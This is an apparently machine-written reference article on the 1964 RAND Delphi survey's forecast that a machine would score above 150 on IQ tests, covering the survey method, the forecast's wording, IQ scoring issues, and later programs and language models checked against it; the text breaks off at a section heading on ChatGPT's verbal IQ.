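# The 1964 RAND forecast of a machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests

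## What the 1964 panel was asked and what it answered

In 1964 a panel of experts forecast that a machine would take standard IQ tests and score above 150. Their middle estimate for the date was 1990. The forecast is one line in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), a survey about the next fifty years from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It is number 18 of 25 forecasts about automation, listed between forecasts of computers that collect taxes and of a universal language. No machine met the description by 1990. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can now answer many IQ questions, which raises the question of whether the forecast has come true late.

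An IQ test is a standardised set of problems, typically in vocabulary, arithmetic, reasoning and visual patterns. A person's score shows how well they did relative to a reference group, whose average is set at 100. On the usual scales, fewer than one person in a thousand scores above 150.

### How the survey worked

T. J. Gordon, a RAND consultant, and Olaf Helmer, who worked at RAND, wanted the forecasts themselves because much of RAND's advice depended on some picture of the distant future. They also wanted to try out a technique, having found almost no tested methods for looking ten to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 were RAND staff, 7 were RAND consultants and 40 had no connection with RAND. The largest professional groups were engineers (20), physical scientists (17), and mathematicians and logicians (14).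 The breakdown doesn't list computing specialists or psychologists separately, though they would seem the best placed to judge when a machine might pass an IQ test.

The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population control, automation, space progress, war prevention and weapon systems. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. The questionnaires are numbered by panel and then by round, so 3.4 is the fourth questionnaire for panel 3, on automation. The appendix names 31 outside respondents who agreed to publication, including Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, but it does not match names to panels or answers, so there is no basis for crediting the forecast about IQ tests (the "IQ item") to any named person.

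The technique was the Delphi method, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Khodyakov (2023) dates its development at RAND to the early 1950s and lists four defining characteristics: anonymity, repeated data collection, feedback to the participants, and a statistical rule for stating the group's answer. By having the experts answer without debating face to face, Gordon and Helmer hoped to avoid some known problems of committees, where a persuasive speaker can win support for a bad argument and people are slow to abandon a view they have stated in public.

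In the second round, each respondent spread probability over a series of time periods, and the experimenters worked out roughly when the running total reached one half. This was the respondent's 50% year, by which he thought the event had an even chance of having happened. In later rounds the experimenters asked for this year directly. The median date is the middle value of all the respondents' 50% years, and the quartiles show how widely those years were spread. On the science panel, for example, the first median date for reliable weather forecasts was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988, meaning that a quarter of the respondents gave a 50% year before 1972 and another quarter gave one after 1988.

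The quartiles in this survey measure how far the respondents disagreed with each other, not the probability that the event will fall between the two dates. A respondent whose 50% year was 1990 thought the machine was as likely to come after 1990, or never, as by then, so a median date of 1990 does not mean that the panel expected the machine in 1990.

### The item through four questionnaires

The automation panel suggested developments in response to questionnaire 3.1, and questionnaire 3.2 listed most of them for the panel to date. An earlier version of the IQ item, "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", appeared in a group headed "Social", alongside an explosion of unrest over unemployment, laws against automation and centralised wire tapping. Respondents were instructed to date gradual developments by when their effect on society would stop being negligible.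 This instruction helps with something like office automation, but much less with machines becoming the most significant intelligence, for which the questionnaire offered no test.

The science panel had nearly the same item on its list. The experimenters announced an early consensus that it would not come soon, if at all, and it is absent from that panel's 31 final forecasts. For the automation panel, Gordon and Helmer replaced the item in questionnaire 3.3 with the availability of a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The answers had a median date of 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025.

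The final round, questionnaire 3.4, kept this wording, "Availability of a machine which comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150", and added a parenthesis. In the parenthesis, "comprehend" is "to be interpreted behavioristically as the ability to respond to questions" that are "printed in English and possibly accompanied by diagrams". The median date moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

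| | Questionnaire 3.3 | Questionnaire 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires returned by the panel | 15 | 19 |
| Median date | 1995 | 1990 |
| Quartiles | 1985 and 2025 | 1984 and 2000 |
| Distance between quartiles | 40 years | 16 years |
| Distance from 1964 to median date | 31 years | 26 years |

Gordon and Helmer present these changes as improvements to the wording of a single question. That describes the last step reasonably well but the step from 3.2 to 3.3 poorly, because a machine could do very well on IQ tests without being the most significant intelligence on earth. Agreement about the date of the first event is no evidence of agreement about the second, so the 1990 date does not show what the automation panel thought about machines overtaking humanity.

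In the last round the respondents also saw some of each other's reasoning. The experimenters put five items, including the IQ item, in a table with the majority's view, a minority opinion and blanks for new dates. The minority opinion that appears to go with the IQ item was that the machine would arrive within 20 years, because people would by then have solved problems such as generalised pattern recognition. This match is based on the order of the entries, but it is likely. The other four items were automated voting, a guaranteed minimum for the world's population, computerised tax collection and the automated interpretation of medical symptoms. Only the last has much to do with pattern recognition, and it had its own minority opinion, about the difficulty of digitising symptoms and the adaptability of bacteria and viruses. Twenty years from the date of the questionnaire is 1984, which was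 also the lower quartile.

The panel agreed about this machine more closely than the survey's experts usually agreed about events so far away. On average, the survey's quartiles were about as far apart as the median date was from the time of the survey, and the median fell about a third of the way from the lower quartile to the upper. For an event 26 years off, that would give quartiles of about 1981 and 2007, but the panel's were 16 years apart. One round earlier, the panel had agreed less closely than usual, with quartiles 40 years apart around a date 31 years off.

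Three of the panels, including the one on automation, also gave the year by which they were 90% sure each event would happen. For events with a median date up to 2000, the 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far off as the 50% year, with a range from 1.6 to 2.0. If the IQ item followed this pattern, its 90% year would be about 2011, with a range from 2006 to 2016. This is an extrapolation from the survey's averages, not a date the panel gave for the item, but it is a reason not to read "1990" as a deadline.

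### Why the answers converged

Gordon and Helmer used the IQ item to show how more precise wording could improve consensus, and they gave the figures without further argument. They acknowledged that it was a favourable example. They had reworded a number of repeated questions and could not show that doing so generally worked. They wrote that in two similar cases from the science panel they could only conjecture that better wording had narrowed the range, and that its effect on the medians was even more uncertain.

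Their reading of the IQ item has some support. Between the last two rounds, the lower quartile moved by one year and the upper quartile by 25, so nearly all of the new agreement came from the late end. One would expect the behaviouristic definition in the parenthesis to have its effect there, because it removed a reason that respondents who doubted any machine could really comprehend anything had for giving a very late date in questionnaire 3.3.

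Besides the new wording, the respondents had seen a summary of the group's earlier answers, which tends to produce agreement by itself. Dalkey (1968), summarizing RAND's experiments with the method in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that a wide initial spread of opinion narrowed steadily over the rounds in most cases. In the automation panel, the final distance between quartiles was typically 0.73 of the original. At that rate, the IQ item's interquartile range would have narrowed from 40 years to about 29. It narrowed to 16, which suggests that something besides ordinary feedback contributed. The comparison is rough, since single items scattered widely around the typical figure and some of the others had new wording too. Feedback also did not always produce agreement, as the same panel's final quartiles for a direct link between the human brain and a computer were 1985 and 2600.

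The late dates came in after the pattern-recognition argument had given the panel a reason for an early date, but the science panel's results count against blaming the argument. The science panel's last questionnaire gave reasons for delay on two items, the correction of hereditary defects and the wide use of personality-changing drugs. The median date for the first stayed at 2000, and the median for the second moved earlier, from 2000 to 1983.

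The panel's membership also changed a good deal. The automation panel returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in the four rounds. According to the appendix, 15% of its members answered all four, 19% answered three, 23% answered two and 42% answered only one. Those percentages and the total of 54 returns fit a panel of 26 people, of whom 4 answered every round and 11 answered once. So between 4 and 11 of the 19 people in the final round had not answered the previous one. Some of the movement from 1995 to 1990, and some of the narrowing, may be due to the change in who answered. Fewer than 19 people may have given a date for the IQ item, because the count includes partly completed questionnaires.

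Clearer wording probably helped, but the survey cannot show how much. To measure the effect, the experimenters would have had to send the old wording to half of a stable panel and the new wording to the other half.

### Reservations about the method

Gordon and Helmer used the result in a sketch of the world in 2000, where automation extends "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". They warned readers not to rely too heavily on any of the predictions, given the small number of respondents, their uneven expertise and the chance of unforeseeable breakthroughs. They used "forecasting" to mean mapping out possible futures rather than predicting a single one.

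The experimenters listed many faults in the experiment, and much of the list bears on the IQ item. They thought that many of the questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and they regretted asking for specific dates for things that would develop gradually. One respondent complained that people who agreed on every point of technology could still end up at opposite ends of a range because they had read the question differently. The experimenters also believed they had diluted the judgment of the best-informed respondents by giving each panel questions across a wide field and by accepting answers from volunteers on other panels. They proposed that future respondents rate their own competence on each question.

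They partly accepted another objection, that medians and quartiles favour the majority over a lone dissenter who may turn out to be right. A dissenter in a Delphi survey can in principle argue his case to the rest of the panel, but they conceded that they had not pressed hard enough for reasons and had given the panels no proper chance to criticise the reasons they did receive. The pattern-recognition argument, for example, reached the automation panel in the last questionnaire, so the other panellists had no later round in which to answer it.

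Ten years later, Sackman (1974) assessed the method much more harshly in *Delphi Assessment*, a RAND report for the US Air Force. Measuring it against the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires, he concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice". He recommended that institutions stop using it until someone had established it experimentally. He cited the 1964 survey as a classic study whose analysis went no further than medians, quartiles and some descriptive plots. With little or no checking of opinions against events, he wrote, the step from opinions to events was "strictly an act of faith".

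The IQ item illustrates his complaint about missing error estimates. If 19 people dated it and they were a random sample of a larger body of experts, a standard 95% interval for that body's median date would run roughly from the lower quartile of the 19 answers, 1984, to the upper quartile, 2000. The five-year shift between the last two rounds is well within that margin. The respondents were not a random sample, because Gordon and Helmer chose whom to approach and about half of those people never replied.

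Sackman also argued that feedback destroys independent judgment, because after the first round everyone knows what the others think. This seems right up to a point, and it makes the close agreement in questionnaire 3.4 weaker evidence than the same agreement among 19 people who had never seen each other's answers. His point about dropouts fits the automation panel less well. He cited a study in which the people who left a Delphi survey had been more critical of it than those who stayed, which would make the remaining group look more united than the full group was. But the automation panel nearly doubled in size over the four rounds, so late arrivals are at least as large a problem as early departures.

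The best evidence on reliability would come from a second panel answering the same question independently. Sackman described one such comparison, in which two groups of experts dated the same 55 events. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the two groups' medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. A defender of Delphi had called this a high degree of consistency. Sackman took it to imply a band of uncertainty 14 years wide, which he thought poor for events less than 20 years away. For a date like 1990, forecast in 1964, a band that wide would be reasonable, but the exact year would not be meaningful.

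His general verdict was more cautious than its tone suggests. He had examined about 150 of several hundred Delphi studies, and he said the evidence suggested but did not prove that most of their results were unreliable. He also allowed that the method might have some value for exploring a subject informally.

Gordon and Helmer had argued in advance that ambiguous questions, uncertain expertise and bias affect the ordinary use of expert advice at least as badly, and that planners will go on relying on experts whatever the critics say. A later paper, *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, defends the wider enterprise without addressing Sackman. It accepts that long-range forecasts are often inaccurate and proposes to judge them by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. The IQ item is hard to judge even by that gentler standard. The panel's disagreement shrank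 by 24 years in a single round, but the wording, the feedback and the membership all changed at once, so there is no way to tell how much of that disagreement was misunderstanding and how much was honest doubt about the machine.

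## What would have to happen for the forecast to come true

Gordon and Helmer gave no rule for deciding whether a forecast had come true. The final wording of the IQ item is more precise than that of most items on their list. It settles some likely disputes about a machine taking an IQ test but leaves others open, including what a score of 150 means.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

The forecast begins with the word "availability". Elsewhere in the automation list, Gordon and Helmer used "widespread use" for teaching machines, household robots and tax computers, and the science panel's list uses "feasibility" for several items. Availability seems to fall between the two, so the machine would have to exist and people would have to be able to use it, but it need not be common. A single working machine in a laboratory is a borderline case. The wording sets no condition on price, and a machine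 that could only do IQ tests would count.

The forecast defines "comprehends" in parentheses as the ability to respond to questions, so a machine that gave right answers without any inner understanding would still count. The machine also would not have to explain its answers or reach them as a person would.

The definition is less clear about memorised answers. A machine that stored the answer key to one published test would score perfectly on that test and might fail every other. An "ability to respond to questions" more naturally means an ability that extends to new questions, but the wording does not require this. Test makers had already faced this problem with people. The 1937 revision of the Stanford-Binet, a leading American IQ test, introduced a second set of questions of equal difficulty as a safeguard against coaching, according to the Science Museum Group's *Test materials for Revised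 Stanford-Binet tests (forms L and M)*. The corresponding worry with language models is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data.

Because the questions are "printed in English", the machine does not have to hear or speak. It also does not have to complete some parts of the best-known tests. In the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), an examiner reads many of the questions aloud, and some tasks involve handling objects. Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale* page lists a set of nine blocks among the materials for the 2008 edition, which test-takers arrange to match a pattern. The forecast's wording fits the written tests that schools and armies gave to large groups better. It is unclear from the wording whether the machine must read the page itself or a person may type in the questions. For plain text this hardly matters, since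 typing in a question doesn't help solve it.

If the questions come with diagrams, as the forecast says they "possibly" would, it matters a great deal whether a person may describe them to the machine in words. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test made up entirely of visual patterns, the test-taker picks the piece that completes a grid. Anyone describing the grid has to choose which features to mention, such as the number of lines or the direction of the shading, and the answer often depends on those features. The machine would then be left with a reasoning problem, with much of the perception already done. The forecast's wording does not forbid such help, but the pattern-recognition argument that apparently went with this item suggests that at least one panellist expected the machine to perceive the diagrams itself. It is also unclear whether "possibly" means that the machine must handle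 diagrams where they occur, or that a test without any would be enough.

The forecast also leaves open which tests count as "standard IQ tests". Neisser (1995), in *Intelligence*, a report by a task force of the American Psychological Association, contrasts tests that use a single type of question, such as Raven's, with more familiar measures of general intelligence, such as the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests, which mix verbal and nonverbal tasks. The Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests qualify under any reading, and Raven's probably does too. An online quiz does not qualify if it lacks a proper norming sample (the group of people whose results set the test's scale).

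The plural "tests" may mean that the machine must succeed on several tests, or it may just refer to IQ tests in general. It is also unclear whether part of a test is enough. Many tests give a verbal IQ as well as an overall one, and the two can differ considerably. In *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, a bulletin from the publisher of the Stanford-Binet's fifth edition, Ruf (2003) describes an 11-year-old with a verbal IQ of 124, a nonverbal IQ of 112 and an overall IQ of 118.

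### What a score of 150 means

Most modern tests report a deviation IQ, which has a fixed average and a fixed standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. How rare a 150 is depends on both. With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 150 is (150 − 100) ÷ 15 = 3.33 standard deviations above the average. About 0.043% of a normal distribution lies above that point, or about 1 person in 2,330.

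| Standard deviation | Standard deviations above the mean | Share of people above 150 | Equivalent score on the 15-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.33 | 0.043%, or 1 in 2,330 | 150 |
| 16 | 3.13 | 0.089%, or 1 in 1,125 | 147 |
| 24 | 2.08 | 1.86%, or 1 in 54 | 131 |

The last column multiplies the number of standard deviations by 15 and adds 100. Some of Raymond Cattell's tests have used a standard deviation of 24, so someone with a reported IQ of 150 might score only about 131 on a Wechsler test.

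In 1964 the main tests given to one person at a time were the Wechsler scales and the Stanford-Binet. The adult Wechsler test dated from 1955, according to RIOT IQ (2026), a test vendor. Macmillan's *Deviation IQ Scores on the WAIS*, a textbook figure, gives its standard deviation as 15. The Stanford-Binet was in its third edition, Form L-M. Its manual was Terman and Merrill's *Stanford-Binet intelligence scale* (1960), and Ruf gives its standard deviation as 16. In theory, the panel could therefore choose between a Wechsler score of 150, which 1 person in 2,330 exceeds, and a Stanford-Binet score of 150, which 1 in 1,125 exceeds.

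In practice, the Stanford-Binet's 150 was probably much easier to reach. The original IQ was a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 150. Form L-M still used this ratio but adjusted it at each age to bring the standard deviation to about 16. The adjusted scores did not follow a normal curve. Ruf reports that clinicians who used the form with gifted children found far more high scores than the curve predicts.

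She also reprints a table of equivalent scores for the two editions. A Form L-M score of 100 corresponds to 96–100 on the 2003 edition, 130 corresponds to 114–121, and 145 to only 122–133. The gap widens towards the top, which supports Ruf's view that the main cause was the type of score. Outdated norms alone would be expected to produce a similar gap all along the scale. The table stops at 145, but continuing its trend would put a Form L-M score of 150 at roughly 125 to 137 on the 2003 edition, which somewhere between 1 person in 20 and 1 in 150 would exceed. This is a rough extrapolation, and much of the experience with Form L-M comes from children. Still, a panellist who had the Stanford-Binet in mind may have been predicting the date of a much less exceptional machine than one who had the Wechsler in mind. The survey does not show which test, if either, the respondents were thinking of.

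A machine also needs an age before anyone can give it an IQ. Its actual age won't work, because by the old ratio of mental age to actual age, a two-year-old computer that performed like a four-year-old child would have an IQ of 200. Adult norms are the obvious substitute, but they vary with age. Canivez (2010), reviewing the 2008 edition of the WAIS, notes that it sets scores separately within 13 age groups. Working memory and visual-spatial skills typically peak in early to mid-adulthood, so the same answers can give a higher IQ against the norms for 80-year-olds than against those for 30-year-olds. Young-adult norms are more demanding and make more sense for a machine.

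### Ceilings, errors and old norms

Every IQ test has a ceiling, the highest score it can give. Ruf puts the usual ceiling for modern tests between 150 and 160, so on some of them a score above 150 may be impossible even with every answer right. The 2003 Stanford-Binet is unusual in having an extended scale that runs to 225. Form L-M could give very high scores to young children, but an exceptionally gifted child of 10 or 11 could run out of hard questions, and anyone scored as an adult may have had little room above 150.

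The limit is lower still for a single part of a test. The 2003 Stanford-Binet has ten subtests, each scored from 1 to 19 with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. A perfect 19 is three standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 145. An overall score can go higher because extremely high scores on every subtest are rarer than an extremely high score on one. Ruf's most able example, a 17-year-old, had the maximum on six of the ten subtests and an overall IQ of 146. A machine with one or two weak areas could fall short of 150 in the same way, however well it did on the rest.

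Scores this high are also imprecise. The standard error of measurement indicates how much a person's score would vary by chance between sittings. It equals the standard deviation times the square root of one minus the test's reliability. The National Research Council's *Mental Retardation* (2002) puts it at about 4 points for tests with reliabilities above 0.90. With a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.93, it is 15 × √0.07, or 4.0. A reported 151 could easily have been a 147 or a 155 at another sitting.

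The council was concerned with scores around 70. The error near 150 is probably larger, because few questions are hard enough to separate people at that level and few such people are in the norming sample. A sample of 2,000 should contain about one person above 150. If it is divided into 13 age groups, most groups will have nobody above 150, so the top of the scale depends largely on a curve fitted to everyone else's results.

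This imprecision matters more for a machine than for a person because a machine can take the test repeatedly. If its long-run average were 146, with a standard error of 4 points, it would exceed 150 on about 16% of attempts. With independent errors, it would have an 82% chance of exceeding 150 at least once in ten attempts. The forecast's phrase "scores above 150" suggests a usual result rather than a lucky one, so a first attempt or an average over several is better evidence than a best score.

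The remaining difficulty is the Flynn effect: over the decades, people have answered more IQ test questions correctly. Publishers therefore test a new sample and reset the average to 100, so the same answers earn a lower IQ on newer norms. James Flynn estimated the rise in the United States at about three points a decade. RIOT IQ lists new editions of the WAIS in 1981, 1997, 2008 and 2024. At Flynn's rate, answers that scored 150 on the 1955 norms would score about 142 on the 1981 norms. They would score about 129 on the 2024 norms if the rise had continued at the same pace, but it has not done so everywhere. The correction is especially doubtful near 150 because, according to Ruf, most of the gains may have come in the middle range of ability.

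Current norms seem a better choice than the old ones, because an IQ is a comparison with other people and "standard" tests are presumably the ones in use when the machine takes them. A machine that passed 150 only on the 1955 norms would have reached a level that was very rare in 1955 but is less rare today. The argument for the old norms is that they fix the level of performance the panel could have known about in 1964.

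### Three readings of the forecast

The forecast's wording leaves so much open that a single verdict would hide several choices about how to interpret it. The three readings below, which are this reference's and not RAND's, make those choices explicit.

The middle reading is closest to the wording. It includes the diagrams and treats an IQ as an overall score, though it requires only one test and the forecast uses the plural. The lenient reading settles every doubt in the machine's favor. The strict reading adds conditions that Gordon and Helmer did not state, but a psychologist would want most of them met before trusting a person's score. Because of the parenthesis, even the middle and strict readings exempt the machine from tasks that can't be printed, such as arranging blocks. The examiner would then have to estimate the overall score from the other subtests or choose a test without such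 tasks.

| | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 150 on | Any recognised test, or its verbal part | One standard test, full score | Several standard tests, full score on each |
| Diagrams | Left out or described in words | Given as images | Given as images |
| Questions | May be familiar to the machine | May be familiar to the machine | New to the machine |
| Norms | Old or new | Current, for young adults | Current, for young adults |
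| Administration | Any, including the best of many attempts | First attempt or average | Publisher's instructions and time limits, one sitting, no outside help |

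## Checking the forecast against 1990 and 2000

No known machine had scored above 150 on a standard IQ test by the panel's median date of 1990, or by the upper quartile of 2000. Programs had been able to answer one or two kinds of IQ question since before the panel finished its work, but none could take a whole test. Two trials from 2003 and 2013 suggest that machines were still a long way from doing so.

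### What a program could do in 1964

Thomas Evans finished his doctoral thesis at MIT in June 1963, about the time Gordon and Helmer were sending out their first questionnaires. It described ANALOGY, a program that solved a kind of picture puzzle common in intelligence tests. Each puzzle consists of line drawings, and the solver has to choose the answer figure that is related to figure C as figure B is related to figure A.

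The program described in Evans (1964), *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, could not process the drawings directly. Evans wrote out each one by hand as a list of coordinates for its dots, straight lines and arcs, though he thought a fairly simple scanning program could have done this. The lists separated the unconnected pieces of a drawing but did not state that one piece was a triangle or that another lay inside it, so they left more for the program to work out than a description in words would have.

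In his main example, figure A is a triangle with a small rectangle inside it and a dot above. In figure B the dot has gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. ANALOGY solved the puzzle in four steps:

1. It split each figure into parts and calculated how they were related, for instance which part was inside, above or to the left of another.
2. It compared the shapes of the parts, allowing for rotation, reflection and changes of size, to find which parts of one figure reappeared in another.
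3. It wrote a rule that turned A into B: remove the dot, and move the inner shape to the left of the outer one.
4. It tried to apply the rule to C and each answer figure, dropping details from the rule until it fitted, and chose the answer that let it keep the most detail.

Two of the five answer figures had the wrong number of parts. The other three gave two possible rules each, and the strongest of the six led to the answer that people choose. On another puzzle, ANALOGY chose figure 3, but most people preferred figure 5.

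Evans never ran the program on a complete set of questions for which he had human scores. He estimated that it could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 puzzles in a test for college applicants, and he expected it to solve about 25 with improvements he had already planned. The median score among college-preparatory students was 17 in ninth grade and 20 in twelfth grade. The program's scores can't be converted to an IQ because they are only estimates and cover a single type of question.

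If the panellists knew about ANALOGY, 1990 might not have seemed rash to them. One programmer had apparently brought a machine close to the level of a typical high-school student on puzzles that people regarded as a sign of intelligence, and the panel was allowing another 26 years. But this reasoning holds only if machines could be programmed to answer other kinds of question as easily, and if researchers kept working on them.

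### The programs of 1990 and 2000

Researchers mostly did not keep working on programs to solve intelligence test problems. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reviewed about thirty such programs, as many as they could find, in *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*. They wrote that after Evans's work and a 1963 program that completed letter series, the subject "sank into oblivion for about twenty years". Cognitive scientists took it up again in the 1980s, mainly to learn how people solve such problems.

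The programs closest to the median date belong to this second period. In 1990, Patricia Carpenter and colleagues published a model of how people solve Raven's Progressive Matrices, and in 1991 Herbert Simon and colleagues published one for series completion. Carpenter's group built one version to imitate an above-average student by letting it track more goals at once. Each model dealt with a single kind of problem, and neither was an attempt at a high IQ. The next programs in Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' history date from 2003, so little had probably changed between 1991 and 2000.

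The panel's dates may therefore have been wrong partly because few people were trying to build the machine. This can't be the whole explanation, because later attempts fell far short of 150.

### A program written to take IQ tests

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, described a program of about 960 lines that answered questions typed into a web page. It searched each question for keywords. If it found "next" and "sequence", for example, it checked whether the numbers fitted one of several common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a fixed amount, and calculated the next number. For word-completion puzzles, it tried every entry in a word list.

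The working version handled little else. Sanghi and Dowe had not yet implemented their ideas for number grids, directions, comparisons, codes and finding the odd one out. They also retyped most of the questions in a format the program could read. When they could not enter a multiple-choice question, as with pictures, they gave the program the average score from guessing, such as a quarter of a point for a question with four options.

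Sanghi and Dowe's program scored between 59 and 112.5 on twelve tests, with an average of 96.27. It averaged about 106 on the eight tests that came from a popular paperback by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but scored 59, 60 and 84 on three tests from websites. Sanghi and Dowe attributed the low scores to questions about language and general knowledge. They had written that a program's performance should ideally not depend on the particular test, since it would be odd for a person to score over 120 on one and under 50 on another. Their own program came close to this, with its best and worst scores more than 50 points apart.

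Even the best score was far below 150, and it is doubtful whether any of the twelve tests counts as a standard one. Sanghi and Dowe thought the program's success might simply show that IQ tests are easy to automate, because an examiner only reads out a list of questions with known answers. They did not present the program as intelligent.

### Known question types and unfamiliar tests

Anyone who takes an IQ test has to understand each question. Most people find this so easy that it hardly affects their scores. In the 2003 trial, the programmers did much of this work for the program in advance. They studied several tests, sorted the questions into types, wrote routines for some of the types and retyped the questions to suit the routines, which left the program to do the final calculation. Sanghi and Dowe acknowledged that a small change in wording could defeat the program, and that it would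 fail a test whose questions it could not identify.

Adding more routines would raise the score without removing this weakness. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this the "big switch" approach, in which a small program recognises the type of problem and passes it to one of many specialised solvers. They found that very few of the thirty or so programs addressed more than one kind of test.

Lovett and Forbus (2017) note that Raven's, although purely visual, predicts well how people will do on verbal and mathematical tests. The score of a program written only for Raven's doesn't predict this, since the program may solve every grid and be unable to read a sentence. This matters for the IQ item because the panel's definition of "comprehends" requires the machine to respond to questions "printed in English", and questions that a programmer has rewritten for it probably don't meet that requirement.

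### A knowledge base takes a children's test

A better test of a general system came ten years later. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues gave the verbal part of a Wechsler test for young children to ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday facts that volunteers had contributed over the web. They published preliminary results in 2013 and *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* in 2015. The test was a commercial one with a proper norming sample, unlike the paperback and website quizzes. The researchers used the real questions under licence, and a psychologist on the team scored the answers.

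ConceptNet stores facts as pairs of concepts joined by a relation, such as "a fawn is a deer". Companion software compresses this collection into a smaller table of its strongest patterns. To answer a question, the system picked out the main concepts, used the table to score possible facts about them and returned the highest-scoring one. The researchers added fewer than 500 lines of code, partly to match answers to types of question. If a question began with "why", the system could only return relations such as "causes" or "used for".

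The subtests use the same scale as those of the Stanford-Binet, with an average of 10 for children of a given age. The examples below are in the style of the test because its real questions are confidential.

| Subtest | Example | ConceptNet's score against four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ... | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
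| Word Reasoning | Name a thing from up to three clues | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

ConceptNet's verbal IQ was 100 when the researchers scored it as a four-year-old, 88 as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old. The score of 100 also depended on which three subtests they counted. The worst three put ConceptNet in the 21st percentile of four-year-olds, and the best three put it in the 79th.

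Many of ConceptNet's mistakes were unlike a child's. Asked in a practice question why we put on sunscreen in summer, it answered, in effect, "used for box". After three clues describing a lion, the last being that it is a big yellowish-brown cat, its top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. Ohlsson and colleagues rejected the conclusion that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. They had also kept their own code simple, so specialists might have got a higher score from the same facts.

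ANALOGY approached high-school level in 1964, but ConceptNet was at preschool level half a century later. Part of the explanation is that Evans wrote ANALOGY for its puzzles, while ConceptNet's creators had probably never considered the questions it was given. The two tests also called for different abilities. ConceptNet received its questions as text and still failed on common sense, which suggests that solving pattern recognition would not have been enough. One panellist had apparently expected the machine by 1984 on the argument that it would be.

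The University of Gothenburg made the closest claim to the target from this period. It announced in 2012 that a program designed by Claes Strannegård, a researcher there, could score 150. Gizmag, a technology news site, reported that earlier programs for non-verbal IQ questions generally scored below 100. Even if accurate, the claimed score is not above 150, and the program was for non-verbal problems such as number sequences, not a full test with questions in English.

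### Scoring the dates

No machine met the forecast by 1990 or 2000 on the lenient, middle or strict reading. Since 2000 was the upper quartile of the answers, about three quarters of the respondents had given such a machine a 50% chance of existing by a year that passed without one.

How bad a miss this is depends on how confident the panel was. In the survey, the wait until the 90% year was usually about 1.8 times the wait until the 50% year. That ratio puts the 90% year for the IQ item at about 2011 (1964 + 26 × 1.8), though this is an estimate, not the panel's own answer. No machine appears to have met the forecast by then either. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) replied to a recent challenge from the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who wanted AI researchers to evaluate their systems with intelligence tests. He would have had little reason to issue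 the challenge if a machine had already scored above 150 on one.

A missed median date is very weak evidence of poor judgment. Suppose the panel was either well calibrated or so optimistic that its dates always came too early. A well-calibrated panel would miss a median date half the time and an over-optimistic one every time, so the miss only doubles the odds that the panel was over-optimistic. A missed 90% year would multiply those odds by ten, because a well-calibrated panel would miss it only one time in ten. This is much stronger evidence, but it depends on the estimated date. The two factors can't be multiplied to give twenty, because a machine that hadn't arrived by 2011 also hadn't arrived by 1990.

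One forecast also cannot show why the panel was wrong. The respondents may have misjudged how hard the problem was, or how much work researchers would put into it. Judging the panel as a whole would take many forecasts. If the panel had dated 20 independent events well, about 10 of them should have happened by the panel's median dates, and the chance of 5 or fewer would be about 2%. Mullins set out to check at least 400 forecasts in a statistical evaluation of long-term forecasting.

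### Later verdicts on the item

RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), lists some of the survey's successes, such as oral contraception and automated translation, and some failures, such as the control of gravity, but does not mention the IQ item. Any early revision of the date would most likely appear in a 1969 follow-up by the Institute for the Future or in Robert Ament's 1970 comparison of the two surveys.

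One online table gives 2016 as the year the forecast came true. The table garbles the forecast's wording and doesn't explain the date. None of the programs that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe would justify a date of 2016.

In a review of old forecasts, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2016), now called Coefficient Giving, places the peak of hype about AI between 1956 and 1973, but warns that people often exaggerate how extreme the hype was. After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level machine intelligence as a medium-term possibility. The RAND panel answered in the middle of the optimistic period, and a similar panel ten years later might well have given a later date. Another Coefficient Giving review discusses how well 100 technology forecasts from Herman Kahn's book *The Year 2000* turned out, but that list is different from the RAND panel's.

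## Checking the forecast against language models' test scores

On the lenient reading, the forecast came true in March 2023, when a psychologist estimated ChatGPT's verbal IQ at 155. On the middle reading, it has probably not come true yet, although GPT-6 Astra came close in September 2026 with perfect scores on a set of picture puzzles. No known result meets the strict reading. Nobody appears to have published a verdict on the forecast that takes language models into account, so the dispute is about how meaningful language models' IQ scores are in general.

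### ChatGPT's verbal IQ

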